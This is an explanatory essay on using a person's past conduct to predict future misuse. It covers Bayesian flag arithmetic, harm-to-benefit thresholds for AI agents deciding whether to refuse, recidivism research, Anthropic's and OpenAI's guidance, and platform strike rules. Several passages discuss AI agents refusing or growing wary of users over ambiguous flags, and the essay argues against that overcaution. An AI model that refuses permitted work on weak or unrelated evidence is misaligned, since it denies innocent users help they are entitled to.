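A supplier may look up an ownerless agent's credit record before renting it a server just to predict whether the agent will pay. Prediction is the simplest reason to condition treatment on past conduct. It applies wherever those who behaved badly before are more likely than others to do so again, whether or not the treatment deters anyone or gives them what they deserve.

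### One flag, then two

Suppose an AI service has 10,000 accounts, and 1% of them belong to people who want to misuse it. Each month a filter scans every account's requests for signs of hacking. It flags 40% of the malicious accounts and 1% of the benign ones.

In the first month, the filter flags 40 of the 100 malicious accounts and 99 of the 9,900 benign ones. One flag therefore raises the probability that an account is malicious from 1% to 29% (40 of 139). Most flagged accounts are still benign, because there are so many more benign accounts than malicious ones.

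If the filter's results in different months are independent, in the second month it again flags 16 of the 40 malicious accounts, but only about one of the 99 benign ones. An account flagged in both months therefore has a 94% probability of being malicious. Odds give the same result with less calculation. The odds that an account is malicious start at 1 to 99, and each flag multiplies them by 40, because a malicious account is 40 times as likely as a benign one to be flagged (0.40/0.01). They rise to 40 to 99 after the first flag and 1,600 to 99 after the second.

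It matters a great deal whether the flags are independent. Suppose the 99 benign accounts all belong to security researchers, whose ordinary work of looking for weaknesses in software triggers the filter every month. All 99 then get a second flag. If the 40 malicious accounts are just as persistent, the chance of malice is still 40 in 139, so the second flag has added nothing. If the filter catches only 16 of those 40 again, the chance falls to 16 in 115, or 14%, because being flagged every month is now more typical of a researcher than of an attacker. An agent that merely counted flags would put the chance at 94%.

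The result also depends on the assumption that 1% of accounts are malicious. A single flag raises the probability that an account is malicious to about 4% if one account in a thousand is malicious, and to 68% if one in twenty is. Services can't know this share exactly because some malicious accounts are never caught, so an agent should be wary of a risk score that looks precise.

### What the prediction permits

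Whether the agent should help depends on the request as well as the 29% probability of malice. Suppose that helping produces a benefit B if the user is benign and a harm H if the user is malicious, and that refusing produces neither. If the probability of malice is p, the agent should refuse when pH is larger than (1 − p)B, or equivalently when H/B is larger than (1 − p)/p.

| What the agent knows | Probability of malice | Refuse if harm divided by benefit is above |
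|---|---|---|
| Only the average | 1% | 99 |
| One flag | 29% | 2.5 |
| Two independent flags | 94% | 0.06 |

A user's record changes whether the agent should help only when the request is neither harmless nor extremely dangerous. A malicious user can do no harm with help on a household budget, so the agent should give it even after two flags. The harm from a working attack on a power grid might be many thousands of times the benefit, so the agent should refuse to provide one to anyone, including users with spotless records. If scanning a company's network for known weaknesses could do ten times as much harm as good, the agent should do it for an unknown user and hold back for one with a flag.

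Prediction gives an agent no reason to treat a flagged user worse on every request. The agent needs to estimate how likely the user is to misuse the current request, and a flag for hacking may be weak evidence that the user will commit, for instance, insurance fraud. How much one failure predicts others depends on its cause. If the seller of the leaking seals lied about testing them, the purchasing agent should also doubt what the seller says about its hoses. But if the seals leaked because one batch of rubber was bad, the hoses may be fine.

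The agent can usually take precautions other than refusal. It could ask a user who wants a network scan to show that they are allowed to test that network. Most researchers can easily do this, unlike most attackers, so asking prevents much of the harm with little inconvenience to the innocent. In a market, the agent could ask for a deposit for the same reason. A prediction based on past conduct supports whichever precaution minimizes the sum of expected harm and inconvenience. For a small order, that may mean taking no precaution.

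Good conduct is also evidence. A malicious account gets through a month without a flag 60% of the time and a benign one 99% of the time, so each clean month multiplies the odds of malice by about 0.61. After one flag, it takes eight clean months to bring the probability of malice back below 1%, and after two flags it takes fifteen. This assumes that the owner used the account and had chances to misbehave. A clean record is not evidence if the account was idle or the agent refused every request. Months of harmless budgeting are also weak evidence of what a user would do with a network scanner.

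### The blameless but risky, and the guilty but harmless

These calculations don't account for guilt, so they can sometimes justify harsh treatment of people who did nothing wrong. If a thief takes over a nurse's account and uses it to write fraudulent emails, the next email from that account is as dangerous as if the nurse had written the earlier ones, and the agent should be as quick to lock the account. But it would be unjust to lock the account as a punishment, because the nurse didn't write the emails.

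People readily accept past conduct as evidence of future conduct when nobody could be at fault. They ignore a faulty tool's output without thinking that the tool deserves it. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to trust the output of an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, and to be more sceptical of unreliable websites.

The nurse, unlike the tool, bears a burden for other people's safety. I think that is a good reason to owe her more than a guilty user would get: a fast way to prove who she is, and no accusation in the meantime.

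In the reverse case, a man once used his employer's agent to steal customer data. He has confessed, no longer has access to any such data, and now wants help with a job application. However serious the theft was, it gives the agent no predictive reason to help him less than anyone else. Someone who feels this is too lenient is appealing to what the man deserves or to the need to condemn what he did, and has to defend that appeal separately.

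The seriousness of a past act also matters differently for sanction and for caution. A sanction should be heavier for a worse wrong, but caution depends on prediction, and for that seriousness is only evidence of future conduct, sometimes poor evidence. When the US Bureau of Justice Statistics followed prisoners released in 2005 for nine years, police rearrested about 88% of those who had served time for property crimes and 79% of those who had served time for violent ones. An agent therefore can't infer the risk of repetition from the seriousness of the offence. Expected harm also depends on what the next crime would be, so the higher rearrest rate doesn't by itself make property offenders the greater danger.

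### How long a record keeps its force

Criminologists have measured how long a criminal record predicts new offences. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura (2009) studied people who were first arrested in New York State in 1980. They looked for the point at which those who had not been arrested again were no more likely to be arrested than the general population of the same age.

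For people first arrested at 18, this took 7.7 years if the arrest was for robbery, 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 3.8 years for burglary. Age at first arrest also made a large difference. After a robbery arrest, it took 8.5 years for those arrested at 16 and 4.4 years for those arrested at 20.

The general population is a fairly lenient standard, because it includes other people with records. Megan Kurlychek, Robert Brame and Shawn Bushway (2007) compared offenders in Racine, Wisconsin, with people who had no record, and found little difference in risk after about seven years. Bushway, Paul Nieuwbeerta and Arjan Blokland (2011) made a similar comparison with Dutch conviction data. Young people with a first conviction took about ten years to resemble people without one, and older first offenders took considerably less time. Those with many convictions took more than twenty years or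 never reached that point.

Even in high-risk groups, the rate of reoffending falls over time. Karl Hanson and colleagues (2014) combined 21 samples with a total of 7,740 sexual offenders. Of those rated high risk on a standard scale, 22% committed a new sexual offence within five years of release. Of those in the same category who had gone ten years without one, 4.2% did so in the next five years.

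Part of this decline follows from the same arithmetic as the eight clean months. People who are going to reoffend tend to do so early and drop out of the group, so the group increasingly consists of people who never would have. People also change as they grow older. Neither process depends on how bad the original offence was or whether a database still holds a record of it. The studies count arrests or convictions, so they miss offences that nobody detected.

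An AI service can't adopt these periods, because an account can change hands overnight, a developer can retrain a model in a week, and an operator's business practices may not improve with age. But the service could use the same method, comparing accounts that have an old flag with accounts that were never flagged, and measuring how many months the first group must go without a new flag before the two groups' rates of new flags match.

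An agent can ignore an old flag for many requests even if flagged requesters are still slightly more likely to be malicious than others. If the flag means the probability of malice is 2% instead of 1%, the agent should refuse when the potential harm is more than 49 times the benefit, rather than 99 times. For any request where the ratio of harm to benefit is outside that range, the flag makes no difference to what the agent should do.

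### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* contains much of this reasoning, though without the numbers. Anthropic asks Claude to treat a user, absent other information, as a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted" adult member of the public. The user's conduct can then change how much Claude trusts them.

The main passage on how trust changes is about operators, but Anthropic applies the idea to users too. Once someone's intentions are plainly harmful or malicious, Claude may take extra care over related requests, even ones it would normally agree to. The intention has to be clear, and a single flag at 29% isn't enough to establish that. The extra care covers related tasks, not everything the person asks for. It is also optional, and Anthropic doesn't describe it as a penalty.

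A second passage goes somewhat further. If a user asks how to whittle a knife, Claude should explain. If the user wants the knife to kill their sister, Claude should refuse, and may stay wary for the rest of the interaction even if the user claims to have been joking or "asks for something else". Ignoring the claim makes sense as prediction, because most people who were serious would also say they were joking, so the claim hardly changes the odds that the user was serious. The phrase "something else" seems to extend the wariness to unrelated tasks, but it fits the rest of the document best if being wary means watching for requests that could serve the same plan, such as help finding out when the sister is at home, and not suspecting requests that are harmless whoever makes them, such as one for a soup recipe.

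The permission lasts for "the remainder of the interaction", so it expires very early. It leaves open what an agent with memory should do when the same user comes back the next day.

Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its answers work more like policies than individual choices. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, and can carry out others even if most senders mean harm. At these two extremes, a user's record makes no difference. The exercise also helps when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Each piece might pass on its own, so Claude can recognise the task only by considering the earlier requests.

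Most of the factors that Anthropic lists for weighing harm would fit into the formula above: how probable the harm is, how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects, and whether the information is freely available anyway. One idea in the document concerns what someone has already done. If someone gets help by lying about their reasons, Anthropic holds that at least part of the responsibility for the resulting harm shifts to them. This affects how much blame Claude bears, but Anthropic doesn't infer that Claude should treat the liar worse afterwards.

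In the version of the constitution on its website, which differs slightly in wording, Anthropic also counts it as a fault if Claude needlessly assumes bad intent or judges a request harmful by its superficial features. In that version, Claude should also refuse to help someone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others "or is a clear risk to others", and a person can meet the second condition without any past wrongdoing.

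Claude treats other AI agents slightly differently from humans. It is suspicious of an agent that has become adversarial because past hostility is evidence of future hostility. It is also courteous to other agents as long as they are courteous too, which is harder to explain as prediction, since being rude to a rude agent protects nobody. This looks more like direct reciprocity. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards humans on the other side of a negotiation, without requiring courtesy in return. Anthropic wants Claude to bring the same core values to humans and AIs in the same role, while staying sensitive to relevant differences, but it doesn't explain which difference justifies making courtesy conditional only for AIs.

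### What OpenAI asks of GPT

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how its GPT models should behave. OpenAI introduced a new version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer.

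KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on OpenAI's new rules on memory, quotes the central rule that GPT "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should weigh how useful the context is against the risk that it is out of date, that the model has misread it, or that it would reach the wrong audience. It shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user asks it to, and it should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred.

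OpenAI wrote these rules mainly to help models serve users, but a model can make the same mistakes when deciding whether to be suspicious of someone. A flag can be out of date, and the model can misread a researcher's work as an attack or treat one bad request as a habit. OpenAI's guidance is more explicit about outdated information than the passages in which Anthropic discusses wariness.

In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent's caution depends on the act and hardly at all on the person. An agent that pays a user's bills automatically should ask before paying if the bank details have changed, even if the supplier has an excellent record. Changed details are a common sign of fraud, and asking does much less harm than paying a thief.

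The rules on openness are harder to apply to flags based on past requests. KIberblick reports that GPT should give complete and correct answers to questions about how it used context. A user who learns that the model has remembered the wrong preference can correct it, and an innocent user who learns of a flag can likewise contest it. But an attacker who gets a full explanation also learns how to avoid the next flag. A service could tell users that a past request is affecting their treatment and let them respond, without revealing exactly how its filter works.

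Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the guidance as using a user's history to adjust without overgeneralising from it. He contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A stored record matters most in one such case, when a user with one ambiguous flag makes a moderately risky request. It is also unclear how closely either company's models follow the guidance. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

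### Judging individuals by statistics

Of the 139 accounts with one flag, 99 belong to people who have done nothing wrong. One of them might reasonably object that the agent is treating her according to what other people with flagged accounts tend to do, when it should judge her as an individual.

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example of why this is troubling. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid to get in. Each spectator is therefore 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, and a claimant in a civil case normally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. Yet it seems plainly unjust for a court to make a spectator pay on that evidence, because it is equally strong against every spectator.

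Frederick Schauer replies in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that evidence that seems individual also rests on generalisations. A court believes an eyewitness because people usually see correctly in good light. If the agent ignored the flag, or if someone hid the record, the agent would still be judging the user by a statistic, the 1% average for all accounts.

The rodeo case is also about liability. A court that orders a spectator to pay is declaring that he sneaked in, whereas an agent that asks a flagged user for proof of authorisation is saying only that the risk is high enough to justify asking, which is true of the innocent 99 as well. Statistical evidence can therefore support caution when it couldn't support a sanction. This defence fails if the agent words its question as an accusation, or if a service treats a risk score as a finding of guilt and bans people because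 of it. Anthropic similarly warns that assuming malicious intent would insult people who ask for legitimate reasons. When a request is almost always benign, Anthropic lets Claude decline without judgement and acknowledge that this user probably means no harm.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. On this view, the agent wrongs the security researcher if it relies on the flag alone when one question would have revealed her job. The more a precaution would burden her, the more effort the agent should make to learn about her.

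These replies leave part of the objection unanswered. If prediction is the only reason for treating people differently, past conduct matters no more than any other trait that predicts equally well. Suppose that 5% of accounts from one country are malicious. By the same arithmetic, a single flag would raise the probability that an account from that country is malicious to 68%, and careful users there would face more suspicion than careful users elsewhere for as long as the average stayed high. Benjamin Eidelson offers a reason to resist this. He holds that respecting people as individuals requires giving due weight to how they have exercised their autonomy. Unlike her country's average, a user's past requests reflect her choices. Eidelson's requirement is a moral constraint on prediction, and an agent that relied on accuracy alone would have no reason to observe it.

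## Repeat-offender rules on platforms and AI services

A service with hundreds of millions of users can't ask each flagged person about their work, so most large services set penalties by a fixed rule. Moderators or software record a strike when someone breaks the service's rules, and the penalty grows with the number of strikes. AI companies now need rules for repeat offenders too, and they are running into problems that social platforms have had for years.

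### The parts of a strike system

The designer of a strike system must decide which violations count, how they add up, what penalty each total carries, when a strike expires and how users can appeal. Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia all publish their rules.

| | Facebook since 2023 | YouTube | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Most posts that Meta removes for breaking its rules | Content that breaks the Community Guidelines, after a first warning | Disruptive editing, in an administrator's judgement |
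| How violations add up | A running total | Strikes within the same 90 days | No fixed total |
| Penalties | A warning, then limits on some features, then (from the seventh strike) posting blocks of 1, 3, 7 and 30 days | A week without uploading, then two weeks, then removal of the channel | Blocks that last from about a day to indefinitely |
| Expiry | One year | 90 days | No strikes to expire, but old misconduct alone doesn't justify a block |
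| Appeal | To Meta | To YouTube | To another administrator, on a public page |

On all three, a serious enough violation leads straight to the heaviest penalty.

A fixed ladder of penalties is predictable, as Axelrod recommended a strategy should be, because users can work out in advance what penalty the next violation will bring. But the penalties can also rise too quickly. Before 2023, Facebook users could not post for a day after their second strike and for 30 days after their fifth. The Oversight Board (2023), which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, had long complained that such penalties could be disproportionate and opaque.

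Meta then moved the first general posting block to the seventh strike in most cases. Bickert (2023), in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, explained that long blocks frustrated people who had made honest mistakes, such as joking about kidnapping a friend to take them out to dinner, and did little to help them understand the rules. The blocks also sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer. A user who can't post for 30 days can't commit the further violations that would get the account removed. Chard and colleagues' agents similarly learned nothing more about low scorers once they refused to deal with them.

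### Blocks that aim only to prevent

Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, administrators are meant to block people to prevent damage or disruption, "not to punish users". They therefore have no reason to block an editor who has stopped misbehaving and is unlikely to start again. The length of a block should depend on how likely the editor is to repeat the conduct, so a long record still leads to longer blocks, but only because it is evidence that the editor may do it again. An indefinite block has no set end date, and an administrator can lift it once the editor shows convincingly that the problem won't recur.

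The policy also allows blocks to deter ongoing disruption. But someone can vandalise ten articles, stop, and escape any penalty, as a dishonest seller can when a buyer always forgives sellers who reform. Wikipedia can tolerate this because other editors can undo vandalism with a few clicks. A marketplace can't recover a buyer's money as easily, so it has more need of a penalty that still applies after a seller reforms.

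Judging each case also takes people. Wikipedia relies on volunteer administrators who read an editor's history before deciding. A platform that removes millions of posts a day can do this for only a small share of its users. Two administrators may also treat the same history differently.

### How an innocent user collects strikes

Suppose a platform's filter wrongly gives a strike to 0.5% of harmless posts, and that three strikes lead to removal. A user who makes 200 harmless posts a year can expect one false strike. Some users will have none and some will have several. If the errors are independent, the number of false strikes roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events happen in a fixed period. With an expected number m, the chance of at least three is

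1 − e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2)

The chance is 8% when m = 1. In a single quarter the user makes 50 posts, so m is 0.25 and the chance falls to 0.2%.

| Harmless posts a year | Expected false strikes in a year | Chance of three or more in the year | Chance of three or more in a given quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 99.7% | 46% |

The last two columns differ because of strike expiry. If strikes never expired, the user with 200 posts a year who never broke a rule would have an 88% chance of removal within five years. With a 90-day expiry, the chance of getting three false strikes within 90 days at some point in a year is about 2%. This is higher than the figure for a single quarter because the 90 days can start at any time.

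A short expiry protects real offenders too. If strikes expire after 90 days, someone who breaks a rule twice every 90 days, or about eight times a year, never has three active strikes at once.

Requiring more strikes before a penalty also protects innocent users. At the same error rate, someone who posted 200 times a year would have had a 26% chance of being wrongly blocked from posting at least once under Facebook's old rules, which started blocking at the second strike. The chance of that person getting seven false strikes in a year is less than one in ten thousand.

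Neither remedy is enough for a user who posts often. Someone who posts 2,000 times a year, or five or six times a day, still has a 46% chance of at least three false strikes in a given quarter and an 87% chance of at least seven in a year. The true error rate may be lower than 0.5%. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that Meta had been removing less than 1% of each day's content, and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. That implies a false-removal rate below 0.2%. Even at 0.2%, the same user would have a 76% chance of at least three false strikes in a year.

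The errors may also not be independent. A nurse who posts about breast cancer screening could trigger a nudity filter repeatedly, as the security researchers did with the hacking filter, and so reach three strikes much sooner than expected from these figures.

### Counting the share as well as the number

Platforms can correct a strike count by comparing it with the user's total number of posts. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires this comparison. Platforms must suspend users who frequently post "manifestly illegal content", for a reasonable period and after a warning. Before doing so, they must consider at least the number of illegal items in a given time, their share of the user's posts, their seriousness and, where the platform can identify it, the user's intent.

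The user with 2,000 posts and ten false strikes has a strike rate of 0.5%, the same as the filter's error rate. Someone who posts twenty times and breaks a rule three times has a rate of 15%. A platform that counts strikes alone would treat the first user as the worse offender.

The share of a user's posts that draw strikes is a poor guide on its own, though. One false strike gives a user with twenty posts a share of 5%, so a small account can look bad by accident. A user who makes ten genuine death threats in 2,000 posts has a share of only 0.5%. To catch that user without punishing the innocent one, the platform has to consider how serious the posts were, and probably have someone read them.

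The law applies the same test to people who report others. A platform must temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. This makes it riskier to try to get a rival suspended with a flood of false reports. However, the article covers only content that is plainly illegal, and much of what earns a strike on Facebook or YouTube is lawful but breaks the company's own rules. For those decisions, another article of the Act requires platforms to enforce their terms in a diligent, objective and proportionate way, but it does not list the same four factors.

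Rates matter even more for AI agents, because they can make far more requests than people can. Suppose a firm's agent sends 10,000 legitimate requests a month to an AI service whose filter wrongly flags one in 10,000. The firm would average three false flags a quarter, with a 58% chance of at least three in any given quarter. A three-strike rule written for people would soon remove many honest firms whose agents send many requests.

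### A way back after removal

An appeal can correct a false strike, but it doesn't help someone who broke the rules and has since changed. YouTube's lifetime bans applied even to these people until October 2025, when it began a pilot programme that lets some banned creators ask for a new channel.

YouTube's announcement, *Second chances on YouTube*, explains that creators don't get their old channel back. They start again without their subscribers, though they may upload any old videos that meet the current rules. They can apply only after a year. During that year they may still appeal, and reviewers judge the appeal by the policies in force at that time. When YouTube reviews an application, it considers whether the violations were particularly severe or persistent, and whether the creator's conduct on or off the platform "harmed or may continue to harm" its community.

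An appeal is for creators who say the ban was wrong, while the new route is for those who may accept that it was right but think it has lasted long enough. The one-year wait applies even to creators who would clearly behave well from now on, so it is partly a sanction. The review that follows is closer to a precaution, at least where it concerns harm that may continue.

Sometimes a platform's rules change after it bans someone. Tech Edition's *YouTube launches pilot programme allowing banned creators a second chance* (2025) reports that the pilot includes people whom YouTube removed for misinformation about COVID-19 or the 2020 US election, under rules that it has since eased. It also reports that the change followed political pressure, including subpoenas from a congressional committee. A ban for conduct that a service now permits has lost most of its purpose, because it no longer prevents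 or deters violations. Someone could still argue that the creator knowingly broke the rules in force at the time.

YouTube excludes creators it has banned for copyright infringement. It doesn't explain why, but US copyright law is probably part of the reason.

### Repeat infringers and *Cox v. Sony*

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects internet companies from damages for their users' copyright infringements if the companies meet certain conditions. One condition is adopting and reasonably implementing a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances". A company that doesn't do this only loses the protection, although people often call the condition a duty to ban repeat infringers. Congress didn't specify how many infringements make someone a repeat infringer.

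Cox Communications, a large US internet provider, had a thirteen-step policy for customers accused of copyright infringement. According to the federal appeals court in *BMG v. Cox* (2018), Cox took no action on the first notice against a customer, sent warning emails after the next six, and responded to later ones with short suspensions that ended once the customer clicked an acknowledgement or spoke to a technician. Cox considered terminating the customer only after the thirteenth notice, and termination was never automatic. For a time, its staff routinely reconnected the few customers they had cut off. The court held that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and so had lost its safe-harbor protection.

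Sony and other music companies then brought a larger case against Cox. They relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), and argued that Cox had knowingly kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded $1 billion. The appeals court later rejected one of the jury's two grounds for liability and ordered a new decision on damages, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

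On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the other ground. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is now liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended the infringement. To prove intent, a claimant must show that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, continuing to serve known infringers isn't enough to make a company liable on this ground.

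Sony had objected that the 1998 Act's protection would be pointless if companies weren't liable in the first place. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026), the Court answered that the Act creates defences for companies and doesn't itself make them liable for serving known infringers. All the justices agreed that Cox should win, but two did not join the majority's reasoning.

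Internet providers now have much less legal reason to disconnect anyone. Even someone who wants to stop piracy could see some merit in this. A notice is an accusation from a rights holder's contractor that no court has checked, and the strike applies to an account that a whole family, or every guest in a hotel, may share. But the only remaining pressure on a persistent infringer is a lawsuit against that person, and few rights holders will think it worth the expense to sue one household.

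### Whether warnings and suspensions change behaviour

Services defend escalating penalties partly by arguing that they teach people to follow the rules. Bickert reported that nearly 80% of Facebook users with few strikes did not violate the rules again within 60 days, and concluded that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation.

That figure has no comparison group. Consider innocent users who post 200 times a year under a filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of their posts. Each would make about 33 posts in the 60 days after a false strike, and 85% of these users would get no second strike in that time, whether or not anyone had explained the first. We would therefore expect a high rate of apparent reform if many of the strikes were mistakes or isolated slips. To find out what a warning does, researchers have to compare people who got one with similar people who didn't.

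Randomised experiments have found modest benefits. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico, 2022) tested a prompt that asked Twitter users to think again before posting something a filter judged offensive. Users who could be shown the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. Part of the drop came from later tweets, not just from changes to the tweets that triggered the prompt.

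Mustafa Mikdat Yildirim and colleagues (2021) tested a threat of punishment in *Short of Suspension*. They found about 4,300 Twitter users who had used hateful language and who followed someone whom Twitter had recently suspended. The researchers used their own accounts to send some of these users one public message warning that they could be suspended too. Over the following week, the share of the warned users' tweets that contained hateful language fell by around 10%, and by 15 to 20% with the most politely worded warnings. The effect faded within a month. The warnings came from strangers, so a warning from Twitter itself might have worked better.

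Removing a post can also affect its author's later behavior. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023), Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West studied 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software deletes a comment when its score for rule-breaking passes a threshold, so the researchers compared comments just above the threshold with nearly identical ones just below. People whose comments Facebook deleted broke the rules less often afterwards. They also commented less at first, but that effect wore off sooner than the drop in rule-breaking. Merely hiding a comment made no clear difference.

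The evidence for explaining removals is weaker because moderators choose when to explain, and they may do so mainly for users who seem willing to learn. In a sample of 32 million Reddit posts, Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert (2019) found that users who were told why a post was removed were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which matters for a service that can't afford to have people write them.

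Suspensions are the hardest to evaluate, since no service suspends people at random. Jonathan Chang and Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) followed Wikipedia editors after their first block ended. Some reformed, some offended again and some left for good. These outcomes were related to whether the editor thought the block was fair. This doesn't prove that a fairer block causes reform, because people who already intend to keep breaking the rules may be quicker to call a block unfair. Still, the study and the experiments together give services a reason to begin with a polite warning and an explanation, which take little effort and do some good. There is much less reason to think that a 30-day block teaches people more than a short one.

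### An attacker with a second account

AI services have a wider choice of responses than social platforms do. An older version of Anthropic's usage policy listed warnings, changes to the product's safety settings, and suspension. Changing the safety settings lets someone keep using the model while it takes more care with them. Suspension is still the usual response to serious misuse, though a case in Canada showed that it can achieve little.

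On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then decided to close it. They did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that the conversations had described scenarios involving gun violence and that some employees had urged the company to alert the police.

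OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but it learned that the attacker had used a second account only after the attacker's name became public. This is the problem of cheap pseudonyms, but with much higher stakes.

O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases, and that reviewers can now refer a user to the police even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a method and a time. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of repeat violators and regular checks of the thresholds that its automated systems use. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

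She also wrote that OpenAI had begun revising the criteria several months before the letter, but didn't mention any review of earlier bans. YouTube judges appeals by its current rules, which can help a creator whose conduct is no longer forbidden. Applying new criteria to old files is equally justified when the question is whether someone is dangerous. Nobody can say whether reviewing this file again would have prevented the attack.

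The ban and the decision not to call the police show how people can mistake a penalty for protection. Closing an account stops someone from misusing that account, but it doesn't stop them from doing harm elsewhere, and it can leave the company knowing less about them. If the company had left the attacker's first account open and watched it closely, reviewers might have seen later warning signs, but the company would also have kept serving someone they thought might be violent.

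British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the changes "cold comfort" for the families and asked for a national reporting threshold that would bind every company (CP24, 2026). Giansante notes that banks must report suspicious transactions, while no law clearly requires AI companies to report dangerous conversations. The victims' families and survivors have sued, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the suits accuse OpenAI's global affairs team of overruling recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies.

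A lower threshold would mean referring more innocent people to the police. Suppose one user in ten million is planning a killing, and reviewers wrongly refer one user in a million. Even if the reviewers catch every real case, the police will get ten false referrals for each true one. Many people would accept that ratio to prevent a massacre, especially if officers begin with a careful conversation. The ratio would be much harder to defend if a referral led to an armed raid or stayed on a person's record after officers found nothing.

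### A rule against cruelty to a model

Most of these rules protect other users or the public, but Anthropic has added one against abusive behaviour towards its models. It announced the change on October 8 in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and the new policy came into force on November 12. The policy forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Anthropic says the rule covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, disagreement, dark fiction and research on models are exempt.

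An older copy of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* gives its purpose as preventing "real-world harm" and promoting responsible use, but it is uncertain whether cruelty to Claude harms anyone. *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) quotes Anthropic as "highly uncertain" about whether its models have moral status.

The penalty is mild. Claude enforces the rule mainly by ending the conversation, which some Claude models have been able to do since August 2025. The policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users (Sood, 2026, *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*), and a user can start a new chat after Claude ends one (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*).

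Ending a conversation is mainly a precaution. It stops the conduct in progress but, unless Anthropic also keeps a record, doesn't affect how Claude treats the user an hour later. It is a weak incentive to behave better, because a determined user loses only the time it takes to open another chat. The rule may still be useful as a way for Anthropic to show users that it regards such cruelty as wrong, even when they face no further penalty.

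Anthropic could deter more abuse by counting ended conversations as strikes. But it would then need to distinguish a cruel user from a novelist who writes brutal dialogue every day, and the novelist's heavy use would create many chances for a mistaken strike. Because it is so unclear whether the conduct harms anyone, ending a single conversation is easier to justify than banning the user.

### Wrongful bans in 2026

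Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta marked both accounts for deletion and accused her of fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't ask for another review. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes her case among many others, and reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition for Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

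Athenia Rodney, who runs the organisation JuneteenthNY, lost her Meta accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta's staff, but got the accounts back only after *The New York Times* intervened. Her case shows a gap in the 2023 reform. The seven-strike ladder protects users from errors about minor violations, but Meta can skip it and remove an account immediately for the gravest accusations. Acting fast makes sense when the accusation is true, but a falsely accused user suffers the heaviest penalty and the worst stigma with no earlier warning.

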